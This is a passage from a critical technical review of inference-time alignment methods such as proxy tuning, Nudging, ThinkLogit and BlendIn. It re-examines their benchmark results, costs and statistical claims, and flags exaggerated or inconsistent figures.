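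The clearest gains came from guidance models trained for the task being tested. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K's training problems scored 40.6 alone and 53.9 when combined with Llama-2-70b. A similar model trained for TriviaQA went from 55.8 to 62.7, almost matching the 63.1 of a fully tuned 70-billion-parameter model. Both smaller models had learned the answer format, and the larger model evidently supplied additional knowledge or arithmetic.

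In a final experiment, the target model was stronger than the guidance model. GPT-3.5 scored 54.2% on multiple-choice questions about recent news, and a Llama-2-7b updated with newer articles scored 37.2%. Steering GPT-3.5 with the difference between the updated and original Llama models raised its score to 56.5%. The relevant gain is the 2.3 points over GPT-3.5 alone, rather than the 19.3 points over the updated Llama, because GPT-3.5 was already the better model. Even the smaller gain is probably optimistic, because Liu and colleagues found the articles by searching for the test questions, which is why they call the updated model an "oracle" expert.

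### Nudging on eleven tasks

Fei and colleagues tested Nudging on three families of models from 2023 and 2024. They used up to 1,000 questions from each of 11 benchmarks, covering maths, commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and two symbolic puzzles. Every model received the same short instruction to answer by reasoning step by step. For maths problems, they took the last number in each reply as the answer. GPT-4o marked the other tasks against reference answers.

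| Model pair | Target | Guidance | Combined | Aligned counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat→Llama-2-70b | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it→Gemma-2-27b | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-1b-it→OLMo-7b | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

On average, the combination beat both of its models in all three model families. It scored 15.4 points higher than the guidance model for Llama-2, 14.6 for Gemma-2 and 9.5 for OLMo. These gains are much larger than the corresponding ones in proxy tuning's instruction tests, even though the guidance model typically supplied only about 10% of the tokens, and about 5% with Gemma-2.

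The average gains for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 are similar, but they are spread differently across tasks. With Llama-2, the combination beat the guidance model on every task, by between 7 and 31 points. With Gemma-2, more than half of the total gain came from one task, joining the last letters of several words, where the score rose from 4.7 to 86.0. The average gain on the other ten tasks was 7.9 points, which is still useful, but the overall average of 14.6 is a poor predictor of the gain on a new task.

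The combination also did not always beat the better of its two models on individual tasks. Llama-2-70b alone scored 2 to 3 points higher than the combination on ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning. With OLMo, one of the two models did better alone on four of the 11 tasks. On questions about dates, OLMo-7b scored 15.2 without guidance and 6.0 with it.

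Fei and colleagues say that Nudging performs comparably to the large aligned models and sometimes surpasses them. The claim of comparable performance seems fair, with the aligned Gemma-2 about 4 points ahead of Nudging. The claim that Nudging sometimes surpasses the aligned models depends on single tasks. Llama-2-70b-chat did badly on the coin-flip puzzle because it tended to answer that the coin had a 50% chance of landing either way. Without that puzzle, it leads Nudging by 58.6 to 57.9. Nudging's lead over the aligned OLMo model likewise disappears without MultiArith, one of the three maths sets, where Nudging scored 71.1 and the aligned model 32.8. On the other ten tasks, Nudging averages 37.8 and the aligned model 39.8.

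Fei and colleagues also varied the sizes of the Gemma-2 guidance and target models on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Larger guidance models helped little, while larger target models improved the results substantially. They interpret this as evidence that a model's core abilities come from pretraining and that alignment adds little. On open-ended prompts, GPT-4o gave Nudging average grades of 4.24 out of 5 with Llama-2 and 4.41 with Gemma-2, close to the aligned models and slightly below in-context alignment.

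### The comparison with rival methods

Fei and colleagues ran plain averaging and proxy tuning on the same model pairs, but on only 200 questions per task because those methods were expensive in their set-up. Their averages over the 11 tasks were:

| Family | Nudging | Plain averaging | Proxy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 70.9 | 65.9 | 61.2 |
| OLMo | 42.0 | 36.9 | 36.3 |

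Both baselines were restricted. Averaging used only each model's five most probable tokens. Proxy tuning assumes access to the whole vocabulary, but here it could use only tokens in the top 100 of all three models. This limit could exclude a token that ranked low before tuning and high after it.

It's hard to tell how much this restriction mattered. On GSM8K, the limited version of proxy tuning scored 42.5 with Llama-2-70b, well above the 32.0 that Liu and colleagues reported for the same models. But the prompts differed, and Fei and colleagues asked for reasoning steps, so the restriction may have lowered the score by less than the better prompt raised it. At least on this benchmark, Nudging wasn't compared with an unusually weak version of proxy tuning.

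The last-letter task again has a large effect on the Gemma-2 results. Nudging scored 86.0 on it, plain averaging 49.3 and proxy tuning 25.3. Without that task, Nudging's lead over averaging falls from 5.0 points to 1.9, and a lead that small could be noise with 200 questions per task. Proxy tuning scored 2 to 5 points higher than Nudging on all three maths sets with Gemma-2. Nudging's lead is more convincing with Llama-2, where it beat averaging on every task and proxy tuning on nine of the 11.

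Fei and colleagues also chose Nudging's threshold separately for each model family "for the best results", but did not tune the two rival methods this way. The threshold study used GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which are among the 11 benchmarks in the averages. Choosing a setting on test questions usually makes a method look somewhat better than it will on new ones. The effect here is probably small, because scores changed little for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5. A comparison on new tasks with the threshold fixed in advance would show whether the tuning mattered.

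### What the combinations cost to run

On 100 GSM8K problems with Gemma-2, Nudging took 286 seconds, plain averaging 3,026 and proxy tuning 5,330. Nudging was therefore 18.6 times as fast as proxy tuning. But all three methods ran through an interface that kept nothing in memory between calls, so every call reprocessed the prompt and the partial reply. This slowed proxy tuning and averaging more, because they make a call for every token, whereas with Nudging the target can generate up to 16 tokens per call.

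Local software normally caches earlier computations. With caching, Nudging ran Llama-2-70b at 0.87 times its usual speed, so each reply took about 15% longer. Liu and colleagues had already timed a local version of proxy tuning, which took 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as the tuned 70-billion-parameter model when its three models ran one after another. The two teams used different hardware and software, but their measurements together suggest that Nudging is perhaps 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as proxy tuning at this size, far less than 18.6 times. Liu and colleagues also report that a trial version running the three models in parallel on separate chips was about as fast as the tuned model, but it used three chips instead of one.

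Without caching, Nudging also wastes computation, because the target writes several tokens ahead and the software discards everything after the first uncertain position. On open-ended prompts, it discarded 48% of the target's tokens with Gemma-2 and 76% with OLMo. Users of a commercial interface that charges by the token would pay for the discarded tokens too.

Emulated fine-tuning can save time with a related trick, in which the small tuned model drafts several tokens and the other two models check them all at once. With drafts of eight tokens, Mitchell and colleagues raised the speed for Llama-2 from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens a second on the Reddit questions, with identical output. The 70-billion-parameter model being steered produced only 9.3 tokens a second on its own.

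### The Llama-3 reversal

An appendix to the Nudging paper covers a fourth model family, Llama-3, with Llama-3-8b-instruct as the guidance model and Llama-3-70b as the target.

| Task | Target | Guidance | Combined | Combined minus guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.7 | 73.3 | 68.5 | −4.8 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 51.0 | 78.0 | 70.3 | −7.7 |
| MultiArith (maths) | 57.8 | 78.9 | 77.2 | −1.7 |
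| MMLU | 57.9 | 64.9 | 66.2 | +1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.6 | 82.7 | 84.3 | +1.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.8 | 72.7 | 72.0 | −0.7 |
| StrategyQA | 63.5 | 65.9 | 57.9 | −8.0 |
| Dates | 38.5 | 56.9 | 56.1 | −0.8 |
| Sports | 48.4 | 68.7 | 50.4 | −18.3 |
| Coin flip | 48.0 | 76.5 | 76.0 | −0.5 |
| Last letters | 34.0 | 21.3 | 42.0 | +20.7 |
| Average | 52.9 | 67.3 | 65.5 | −1.7 |

Fei and colleagues don't print the averages, but their scores are enough to calculate them. The combination's average was 12.6 points higher than the target's but 1.7 points lower than the guidance model's, so a user would have done better on average to run the 8-billion-parameter guidance model alone, without the 70-billion-parameter target. The combination's gap recovered, 60%, doesn't show this unless it is compared with the 69% that the guidance model recovers alone.

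The loss would be larger without the last-letter task, and the result on that task is doubtful. Fei and colleagues explain that the aligned Llama-3 models write the letters in upper case, which the scoring counts as wrong. Ignoring case raises Llama-3-70b-instruct from 2.7% to 94%. They don't give a corrected score for the guidance model, but it also writes the letters in upper case, so its 21.3 is probably much too low. On the other ten tasks, the combination averages 67.9 and the guidance model 71.9. On StrategyQA, the combination does worse than either model alone.

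Fei and colleagues attribute this to Llama-3's alignment training, which Meta also used to strengthen maths, coding and reasoning. They argue that this made the small aligned model better than the large pretrained one at many of the tasks. They cite Meta's results on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the 8-billion-parameter instruct model scored 51.9 and the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model scored 41.4, even with worked examples in its prompt. On those tasks, a method that has the large target model write most of the reply is therefore relying on the weaker model.

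This explanation fits the table well, since the target was ahead of the guidance model on only two of the 11 tasks, and one of those was the last-letter task with its scoring problem. If the explanation is right, the reversal should be common in newer families, because developers have continued to put reasoning and coding into the later stages of training. Nudging would then be useful only where the pretrained target still has knowledge or abilities that the small aligned model lacks. Fei and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for example with a small Llama-3 model that had received only ordinary instruction training.

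A weak suggestion from the guidance model can also spoil an answer that the target model would get partly right on its own. In an example from Fei and colleagues, the prompt asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. Llama-2-70b alone produced words like "young" and "yummy", then began repeating itself. With Nudging, the guidance model opened with a polite introduction, and the target then abandoned the constraint and copied part of its instructions.

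### Guidance from another model family

Fei and colleagues tested cross-family guidance on one target, Gemma-2-27b, with two guidance models. The Gemma-2 rows below come from their main experiment.

| System | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b (target) | 6.7 | 17.7 |
| OLMo-7b-it alone | 14.1 | 49.8 |
| OLMo-7b-it→Gemma-2-27b | 43.3 | 64.4 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat alone | 25.5 | 40.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat→Gemma-2-27b | 65.3 | 67.0 |
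| Llama-2-70b-chat | 48.5 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it alone | 63.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it→Gemma-2-27b | 74.6 | 66.8 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it (aligned counterpart) | 85.4 | 75.1 |

Both cross-family pairs pass the stricter test easily. With Llama-2-7b-chat, the combination scored 39.8 points higher than the guidance model on GSM8K and 26.1 points higher on MMLU. These are among the paper's largest gains over a guidance model.

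Fei and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which the combination beat Llama-2-70b-chat. This means that a developer who has only the aligned Llama-2 models when a stronger pretrained model arrives would do better to guide the new model with the smallest old one than to keep using the largest old one. But the result mostly reflects how much stronger the newer target, Gemma-2-27b, was. Gemma-2-27b's own aligned counterpart scored 85.4 on GSM8K, 20 points above the combination. Measured against that counterpart, the combination recovered 74% of the gap on GSM8K and 86% on MMLU.

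Gemma-2-2b-it, with only 2 billion parameters, scored 63.8 on GSM8K by itself, almost as much as the cross-family pair of Llama-2-7b-chat and Gemma-2-27b. A developer who could get a small aligned model from the new family would therefore gain very little on school maths from the cross-family pair. But on MMLU, the cross-family pair scored 9.5 points higher than Gemma-2-2b-it and about the same as the within-family pair.

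The choice of guidance model also mattered more here than in the experiment on model size. Replacing Llama-2-7b-chat with OLMo-7b-it lowered the GSM8K score by 22 points, although the two have about the same number of parameters. Size may matter little within one well-trained family, but these results don't support the idea that any small aligned model will work. Two model pairs that share one target are also limited evidence about cross-family use. Gan and colleagues' later re-run of Nudging covers more combinations.

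### Logit arithmetic for long reasoning

In 2025 researchers began to use proxy tuning's formula to transfer a skill instead of a style of reply. Reasoning models write long solutions in which they check their work and go back after mistakes, but teaching a large model to do this is expensive. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer the behaviour from a small model to a large one. At its default strength, their method, ThinkLogit, is ordinary proxy tuning that uses the difference in scores between a small model before and after reasoning training.

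The main target was Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba. The guidance model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on solutions generated by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Zhang and colleagues used four sets of competition maths problems, 198 doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 200 programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Each model made eight attempts at every problem, each of at most 8,192 tokens, and the scores are averages over the attempts.

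| Benchmark | Target | Guidance | Combined | Target after full reasoning training | Gain over the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 45.8 | 6.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 35.0 | 0.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 5.0 |
| MATH, level 5 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 72.7 | 7.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 | 4.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 75.4 | 5.8 |

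Zhang and colleagues report results for the guidance model alone, and they highlight the gain over whichever model was better on each benchmark, which averages 5.0 points. Their abstract leads with a 21.5% relative improvement over the target, an average rise from 35.0 to 42.5. On AIME 2025 there was essentially no gain. In 240 attempts, eight at each of 30 problems, the combination succeeded 46 times and the guidance model alone 45 times.

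The method recovered 30% of the gap to the fully trained model in the table, which learned from 800,000 examples, and 45% of the gap to a model of the same size trained on only 1,000 examples. The second comparison weakens the case for the method more, because training on 1,000 examples doesn't take much compute and gave an average score of 51.7. The limit of 8,192 tokens may also lower the scores of models that reason at length, including the guidance model, so some of these differences could change with a higher limit.

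As with Llama-3, the small model's advantage was a skill acquired in later training, but this time the combination beat both models. One possible reason is that ThinkLogit applies the effect of training at every token, while Nudging keeps the target model's own tokens wherever that model is confident. Another is that Qwen2.5-32B was better than its guidance model on three of the six benchmarks and so had more to contribute than Llama-3-70b did. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so they can't show which explanation is right.

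Zhang and colleagues also trained the guidance model further, on 10,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions to problems that only one of the two models, guidance or target, had solved. The average score rose from 42.5 to 43.5, but the programming score fell from 54.1 to 52.4, probably because all the training pairs came from maths problems. This version also loses part of the method's appeal, since someone has to train the small model for a particular target.

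In a cross-family test, the same guidance model improved Llama, OLMo and EXAONE targets on a set of 500 maths problems. The largest gain over the target alone was 25.9 points, for EXAONE-3.5-32B-Instruct. Because the models had different vocabularies, the researchers matched each token to the one with the most similar spelling. Judging whether the combination succeeded also requires the guidance model's own score on these problems, because that model had been trained specifically for reasoning.

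Two further pairs used small models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its answers are correct. For these pairs, the results include each model's score on its own. A guidance model that scored 30.0 on AIME 2024 raised the score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, already a strong reasoning model, from 45.8 to 47.5. The combination beat the better model in both pairs and both years of AIME, by 1.7 to 2.9 points, but each gain amounts to between four and seven extra correct answers out of 240 attempts at that year's 30 problems.

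*ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the idea to models that take images as well as text. It adds the difference between the scores of a small visual reasoning model and an untrained counterpart to a larger model's scores. In its conclusion, the paper claims consistent improvements over the large model across model sizes on spatial, mathematical and multi-subject problems, but doesn't compare the combination with the small reasoning model alone. Given the Llama-3 results, such a gain can't be taken as evidence that the combination is better than its guidance model.

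## Results across a grid of model pairs

Fei and colleagues tested cross-family guidance on a single target, whereas Gan and colleagues used a full grid, in which three small aligned models (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Gemma-3-1b-it and Qwen3-1.7B) each guided three pretrained models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen3-8B-Base). Three of the nine pairs are within a family and six are across families, and the analysis covers six benchmarks. Below, Qwen→Llama means Qwen3-1.7B guiding Llama-3.1-8B, and the other pairs are written the same way.

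Nudging worked much better for some pairs than for others. Gan and colleagues concluded that it accepts too many bad suggestions, and they designed BlendIn's weighted mixing to address this.

### Nudging's gains and losses by pair

The published comparison between BlendIn and Nudging leaves out the three pairs with Qwen3-8B-Base as the target and uses only three of the six benchmarks: GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest. For each benchmark, Gan and colleagues drew one random sample of 100 questions and used it for every pair. The table gives the GSM8K and TruthfulQA results as the share of correct answers.

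| Pair | GSM8K: target | Nudging | BlendIn | TruthfulQA: target | Guidance | Nudging | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen→Llama | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Qwen→Gemma | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gemma→Llama | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama→Gemma | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama→Llama | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
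| Gemma→Gemma | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

On GSM8K, Nudging improved on the target alone in every pair, by 16 to 48 points. The choice of guidance model made a large difference. The same Llama target scored 0.59 with Gemma's guidance and only 0.27 with Qwen's. Every combination scored well below the aligned counterparts, which reached 0.87 (Llama) and 0.86 (Gemma).

The results on TruthfulQA were quite different. The Llama target scored 0.58 by itself, and Nudging lowered that score with all three guidance models, by 7 to 13 points. The Gemma target gained 7 points from Llama's guidance, 3 from Gemma's and nothing from Qwen's.

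The methods compare even less favourably with the better of the two models in each pair. On GSM8K, the small guidance model Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.53 alone, far higher than when it guided the 8-billion-parameter target in Qwen→Llama. Qwen→Gemma scored about the same as its guidance model alone. Gemma-3-1b-it scored 0.45 alone, and both pairs it guided scored clearly higher, by 14 and 21 points with Nudging. On TruthfulQA, BlendIn scored 1 to 8 points below the better of its two models in all six pairs.

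Gaps of that size are within the noise for 100 questions, so the TruthfulQA results don't prove that blending does harm. But they contradict Gan and colleagues' claim that BlendIn improved on the unaligned targets even when those targets outperform the guidance models. The Llama target outperformed the guidance models, and BlendIn scored 7 or 8 points below it.

### High intervention rates and poor scores

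The main finding from the grid is that pairs tend to score worse the more often the guidance model intervenes. Gan and colleagues call this the intervention paradox, since one might expect guidance from an aligned model to help. They attribute it to a feedback loop in which a bad suggestion makes the target model less certain, which triggers more interventions.

The Qwen-guided pairs had intervention rates from 22% to 34% across GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest, and the lowest Nudging scores on GSM8K and XSTest. Pairs combining Gemma and Llama had rates from 9% to 28%. Gan and colleagues report that intervention rate and score had a statistically significant correlation on all three benchmarks, which is why they chose them for testing BlendIn.

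Nine pairs are very few for a correlation. Whether a correlation r differs significantly from zero depends on

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where n is the number of pairs. With n = 9, r has to be beyond about ±0.67 to reach p = 0.05. Even a correlation that passes may be very imprecise. If the observed value were −0.7, the usual 95% interval would run from about −0.07 to −0.93, so the real relation could be close to perfect or barely there.

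The formula also assumes the nine pairs are independent, but each guidance model appears in three of them, as does each target. If something about Qwen3-1.7B makes it a poor guide, that alone produces three bad pairs. In the extreme case where only the guidance model matters, there are effectively three observations instead of nine, and r would need to exceed 0.99 to be significant.

The six pairs in the main comparison allow a partial check if one combines the intervention rates from the small samples and the full test sets. On XSTest, the correlation between rate and score is about −0.9, mostly because both Qwen-guided pairs have high rates and low scores. Among the other four, Gemma→Gemma had the highest rate, 28%, and tied for the second-best score. On TruthfulQA, the correlation is only about −0.3, and Qwen→Llama had the second-best Nudging score of the six despite a rate of around 31%.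 Much of the reported relation on TruthfulQA must therefore come from the three pairs with the Qwen target, or from runs with different scores.

Even a correlation would not establish the feedback loop, because some property of the guidance model could separately raise the intervention rate and lower the score. General ability is the obvious candidate, since a weak model gives wrong answers and also writes text that is hard for a stronger model to continue. But ability can't fully explain the GSM8K results, where Qwen3-1.7B scored higher than Gemma-3-1b-it when each ran alone but was a much worse guide. A difference in style or answer format might also have both effects. The feedback loop remains possible too. A direct test would insert good and bad suggestions at the same positions and count the uncertain positions that follow.

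The intervention rate is convenient because users can measure it without knowing the right answers. Gan and colleagues recommend it as a quick warning sign, but it is a rough one. On the full GSM8K test set, Qwen→Llama and Qwen→Gemma had nearly the same rate (22.4% and 23.5%), but Nudging scored 0.29 with the first pair and 0.50 with the second. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict which models are compatible and that users still have to test each pair.

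### The null result for vocabulary overlap

Gan and colleagues found no significant evidence for another explanation of the bad pairs, that the two models consider different tokens. They measured the overlap between the models' 50 most probable tokens and correlated it with performance over the same nine pairs. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to +0.05 over the six benchmarks, and none was close to significant. A stricter measure, which counted only the top tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, also gave no significant correlations.

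Nine pairs are too few to support their conclusion that overlap doesn't predict performance. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would make overlap a useful predictor, a study of nine independent pairs would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The correlation of −0.25 they found on MMLU is compatible with true values from roughly −0.8 to +0.5.

The test's power depends mainly on the number of pairs and on how well the measure captures what matters. The paper argues that counting 50 tokens gives the most power because it makes the overlapping set as large as possible, but including more low-probability tokens doesn't add any pairs. The stricter measure gave a correlation further from zero on all six benchmarks, with the strongest at −0.35. These correlations were all negative, so more overlap went with lower scores, the opposite of what one would expect if overlap helped. With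 so few pairs, this may well be chance.

Across the grid, the result is significant for intervention rate but not for overlap. This difference is weaker evidence for preferring one explanation to the other than it seems, because both results come from the same nine model pairs and have the same wide margins of error.

### Limiting and filtering the guidance

If too many interventions cause poor performance, reducing their number should help. Gan and colleagues tried this on GSM8K by rejecting all further guidance once the intervention rate passed 15%.

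| Pair | Nudging | Nudging with 15% cap | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen→Llama | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Qwen→Gemma | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Gemma→Llama | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Llama→Gemma | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The cap lowered every score, including those of the two pairs with too much intervention. Gan and colleagues take this as proof that one has to filter out harmful suggestions and keep good ones. The result also counts against the simplest reading of their paradox. For a given pair, less guidance lowered the score, so the average suggestion was evidently helping, even when it came from Qwen.

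Llama→Gemma lost the most, 9 points, although its average intervention rate was already below the 15% cap. This is probably because interventions cluster, so some replies have rates well above the average. If the cap applies to the running rate within a reply, a single intervention in the first few tokens is enough to exceed it, and the cap would then remove most of the guidance after the opening words. The cap is therefore a poor test of moderate intervention.

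*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also argues for intervening rarely, but for a different reason. It proposes steering only at the decision points that matter most for alignment, which it identifies by the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are. This is similar to the uncertainty trigger in Nudging and BlendIn. On this view, where a method intervenes matters more than how often, which would also explain why a simple cap on interventions fails.

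Gan and colleagues also tested their discrete filter, which accepts or rejects suggestions one at a time, on Llama→Llama, Gemma→Gemma and Qwen→Llama. Of the nine results, six were worse than Nudging's, two were better by one or two questions, and one was equal. The losses were largest on TruthfulQA, where Qwen→Llama fell from 0.48 to 0.22. The Llama target scores 0.58 there without guidance, so the filter evidently did more than return the target to its normal behaviour. A reply that follows one model's guidance for a few words and then loses it can apparently be worse than either model's own reply.

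### Where the 50% comes from

The abstract of the BlendIn paper promises consistent improvements of "up to 50%" on challenging model pairs. Gan and colleagues report only one improvement of that size, for Llama→Gemma on XSTest:

| Pair, XSTest | Nudging | BlendIn | Extra prompts out of 100 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen→Llama | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1 | 33% |
| Qwen→Gemma | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0% |
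| Gemma→Llama | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0% |
| Llama→Gemma | 0.10 | 0.15 | 5 | 50% |
| Llama→Llama | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemma→Gemma | 0.10 | 0.14 | 4 | 40% |

An increase from 10 prompts to 15 could easily be chance. Both methods answered the same prompts, so the right test uses only the prompts where one method succeeded and the other failed. In the best case for BlendIn, there were five such prompts and it won them all. If either method were equally likely to win each prompt, the probability that one of them would win all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Any losses would raise the p-value. With six wins and one loss, for example, the score would still rise by five prompts, but p would be 0.125.

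No other difference between the methods in the small samples exceeded five questions, so none of the 18 comparisons could have reached significance by itself. BlendIn scored higher in ten of them and tied in eight. This is what Gan and colleagues mean by a consistent pattern, and it deserves some weight, but it is hard to say how much because the comparisons reuse the same 300 questions and the same few models. In total, BlendIn got 28 more answers right out of 1,800, a gain of about 1.6 percentage points.

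One of those ten gains is also in doubt. For Gemma→Gemma on XSTest, the main results list BlendIn at 0.14, a 40% improvement over Nudging's 0.10. But the appendix that compares BlendIn with the discrete filter lists BlendIn at 0.10. If the appendix is right, BlendIn did not improve on Nudging and scored below the filter's 0.12.

It is also odd to describe the 50% as a gain on a challenging pair, because Gan and colleagues give that pair, Llama→Gemma, as an example of low intervention and good baseline performance when they explain their choice of pairs. Its Nudging score on XSTest was one of the higher ones, and its intervention rate of about 20% was the lowest they report for that benchmark. For the Qwen-guided pairs, which they do consider difficult, the largest relative gain is the 33% on XSTest, which amounts to one prompt.

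### The full test sets

Gan and colleagues then ran three of the pairs on the full test sets, which gives a much better estimate.

| Benchmark | Pair | Nudging, 100 questions | BlendIn, 100 questions | Nudging, full set | BlendIn, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen→Llama | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| GSM8K | Qwen→Gemma | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GSM8K | Llama→Gemma | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
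| TruthfulQA | Qwen→Llama | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen→Gemma | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama→Gemma | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| XSTest | Qwen→Llama | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| XSTest | Qwen→Gemma | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| XSTest | Llama→Gemma | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The pair behind the 50% figure scored 0.90 with both methods. Six of the nine differences round to 0.00, and the largest is 0.02. The average gain over these nine comparisons fell from 2.0 points in the small samples to 0.4 on the full sets. The 4-point gain for Qwen→Llama on GSM8K, which the paper also highlights, disappeared. BlendIn must often choose the same token as Nudging, so identical scores are unsurprising.

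The paper gives each method its own confidence interval, and the intervals overlap almost completely. There could still be a real difference, because the methods answer the same questions and a paired test can detect smaller effects. The gain of 0.01 on TruthfulQA's 817 questions is about eight answers, which would be significant if BlendIn got hardly any questions wrong that the other method got right. The paper doesn't report how many questions only one of the methods got right.

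Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the individual improvements are modest and don't consistently reach statistical significance, but they see a pattern in which BlendIn helps where intervention is high and does no harm elsewhere. They expect larger gains from tuning the blend weight for each task and from using larger guidance models.

The pattern depends on the threshold for high intervention. The three cases in which BlendIn improved results had intervention rates of 31.5%, 35.3% and 35.4%, and the paper describes high intervention at this point as more than 31%. Qwen→Gemma on TruthfulQA had a rate of 30.9% and showed no gain. Elsewhere the paper treats rates from 22% as high, and by that standard the full sets contain seven high-intervention cases, four of which show no gain. BlendIn may still help only at very high rates, but a threshold chosen after seeing the results needs testing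 on other pairs.

### Scores that do not fit together

The XSTest scores are also inconsistent. Nudging scored 0.10 for Llama→Gemma in the sample of 100 and 0.90 on the full set. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because a score of 0.90 on the full set of 250 means only 25 wrong answers, so any 100 answers must include at least 75 correct ones. Gan and colleagues must have changed the scoring or the set-up between the two runs, but they don't mention a change. A reversed scale doesn't explain the scores for both pairs. It would turn 0.10 into 0.90, but it would also turn the sample score of 0.03 for Qwen→Llama into 0.97, and that pair scored 0.52 on the full set.

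The small-sample results contain a similar inconsistency. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1b-it, running alone, scored 0.94 and 0.96 on XSTest. Their much larger aligned counterparts scored 0.15 and 0.14, about the same as the best combinations. The small guidance models were probably scored differently, because on a single scale they would be more than six times as good as larger models that went through full alignment training, which is hard to believe.

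The size of the full XSTest set is unclear as well. The published 95% interval for a score of 0.90 is plus or minus 0.037. The usual formula for the half-width is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

and with p = 0.90 it gives n of about 250. The intervals for the other two pairs imply the same number, while the intervals for GSM8K and TruthfulQA match their known sizes. Perhaps the full run used only XSTest's 250 safe prompts. In that case a high score ought to mean that a model complied with harmless requests, and it would say nothing about refusing harmful ones. But the paper describes the whole benchmark as adversarial safety prompts, so a reader can't be sure whether 0.90 is good compliance or good refusal.

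A third discrepancy concerns BlendIn's own settings. An appendix varies the uncertainty threshold and the blend weight for Qwen→Llama on the full test sets:

| Threshold | Weight on guidance | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | adaptive | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 (default) | adaptive (default) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | adaptive | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
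| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The default settings score 0.12 on GSM8K here but 0.29 in the full-set comparison with Nudging, for the same model pair and apparently the same questions. On TruthfulQA they score 0.30 here and 0.47 there. Greedy decoding should give nearly the same output each time, so something else must have differed. The 0.12 is not obviously a typo, because a fixed weight of 0.7 also scored 0.12.

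The conflict matters because this is the only place where the paper compares BlendIn's adaptive weight with a fixed one. If the appendix scores are correct, a half-and-half mixture at uncertain positions beat the adaptive weight by 16 points on GSM8K and 12 on TruthfulQA, and tied with it on XSTest. BlendIn with its default settings would also be far worse than Nudging on the two question-answering benchmarks. If the higher scores from the full-set comparison are correct, the adaptive weight is about equal to the best fixed weight on each benchmark, which would be an advantage because users would not have to tune the weight.

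Gan and colleagues conclude instead that users should tune both settings for each task. They suggest trying three weights and then three thresholds on 100 questions, which takes about half an hour. But a score on 100 questions has a standard error of up to five points. If the errors were independent, the best of six equally good settings could look about six points better than it really is. So the tuning could produce an apparent gain larger than any that BlendIn achieved over Nudging.

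### Why hard pairs tend to improve anyway

Gan and colleagues focus on pairs that already did badly with Nudging. This is natural for a method meant to repair failures, but it favours the new method through regression to the mean. Unusually low scores are typically due in part to bad luck, which is unlikely to recur on the next measurement.

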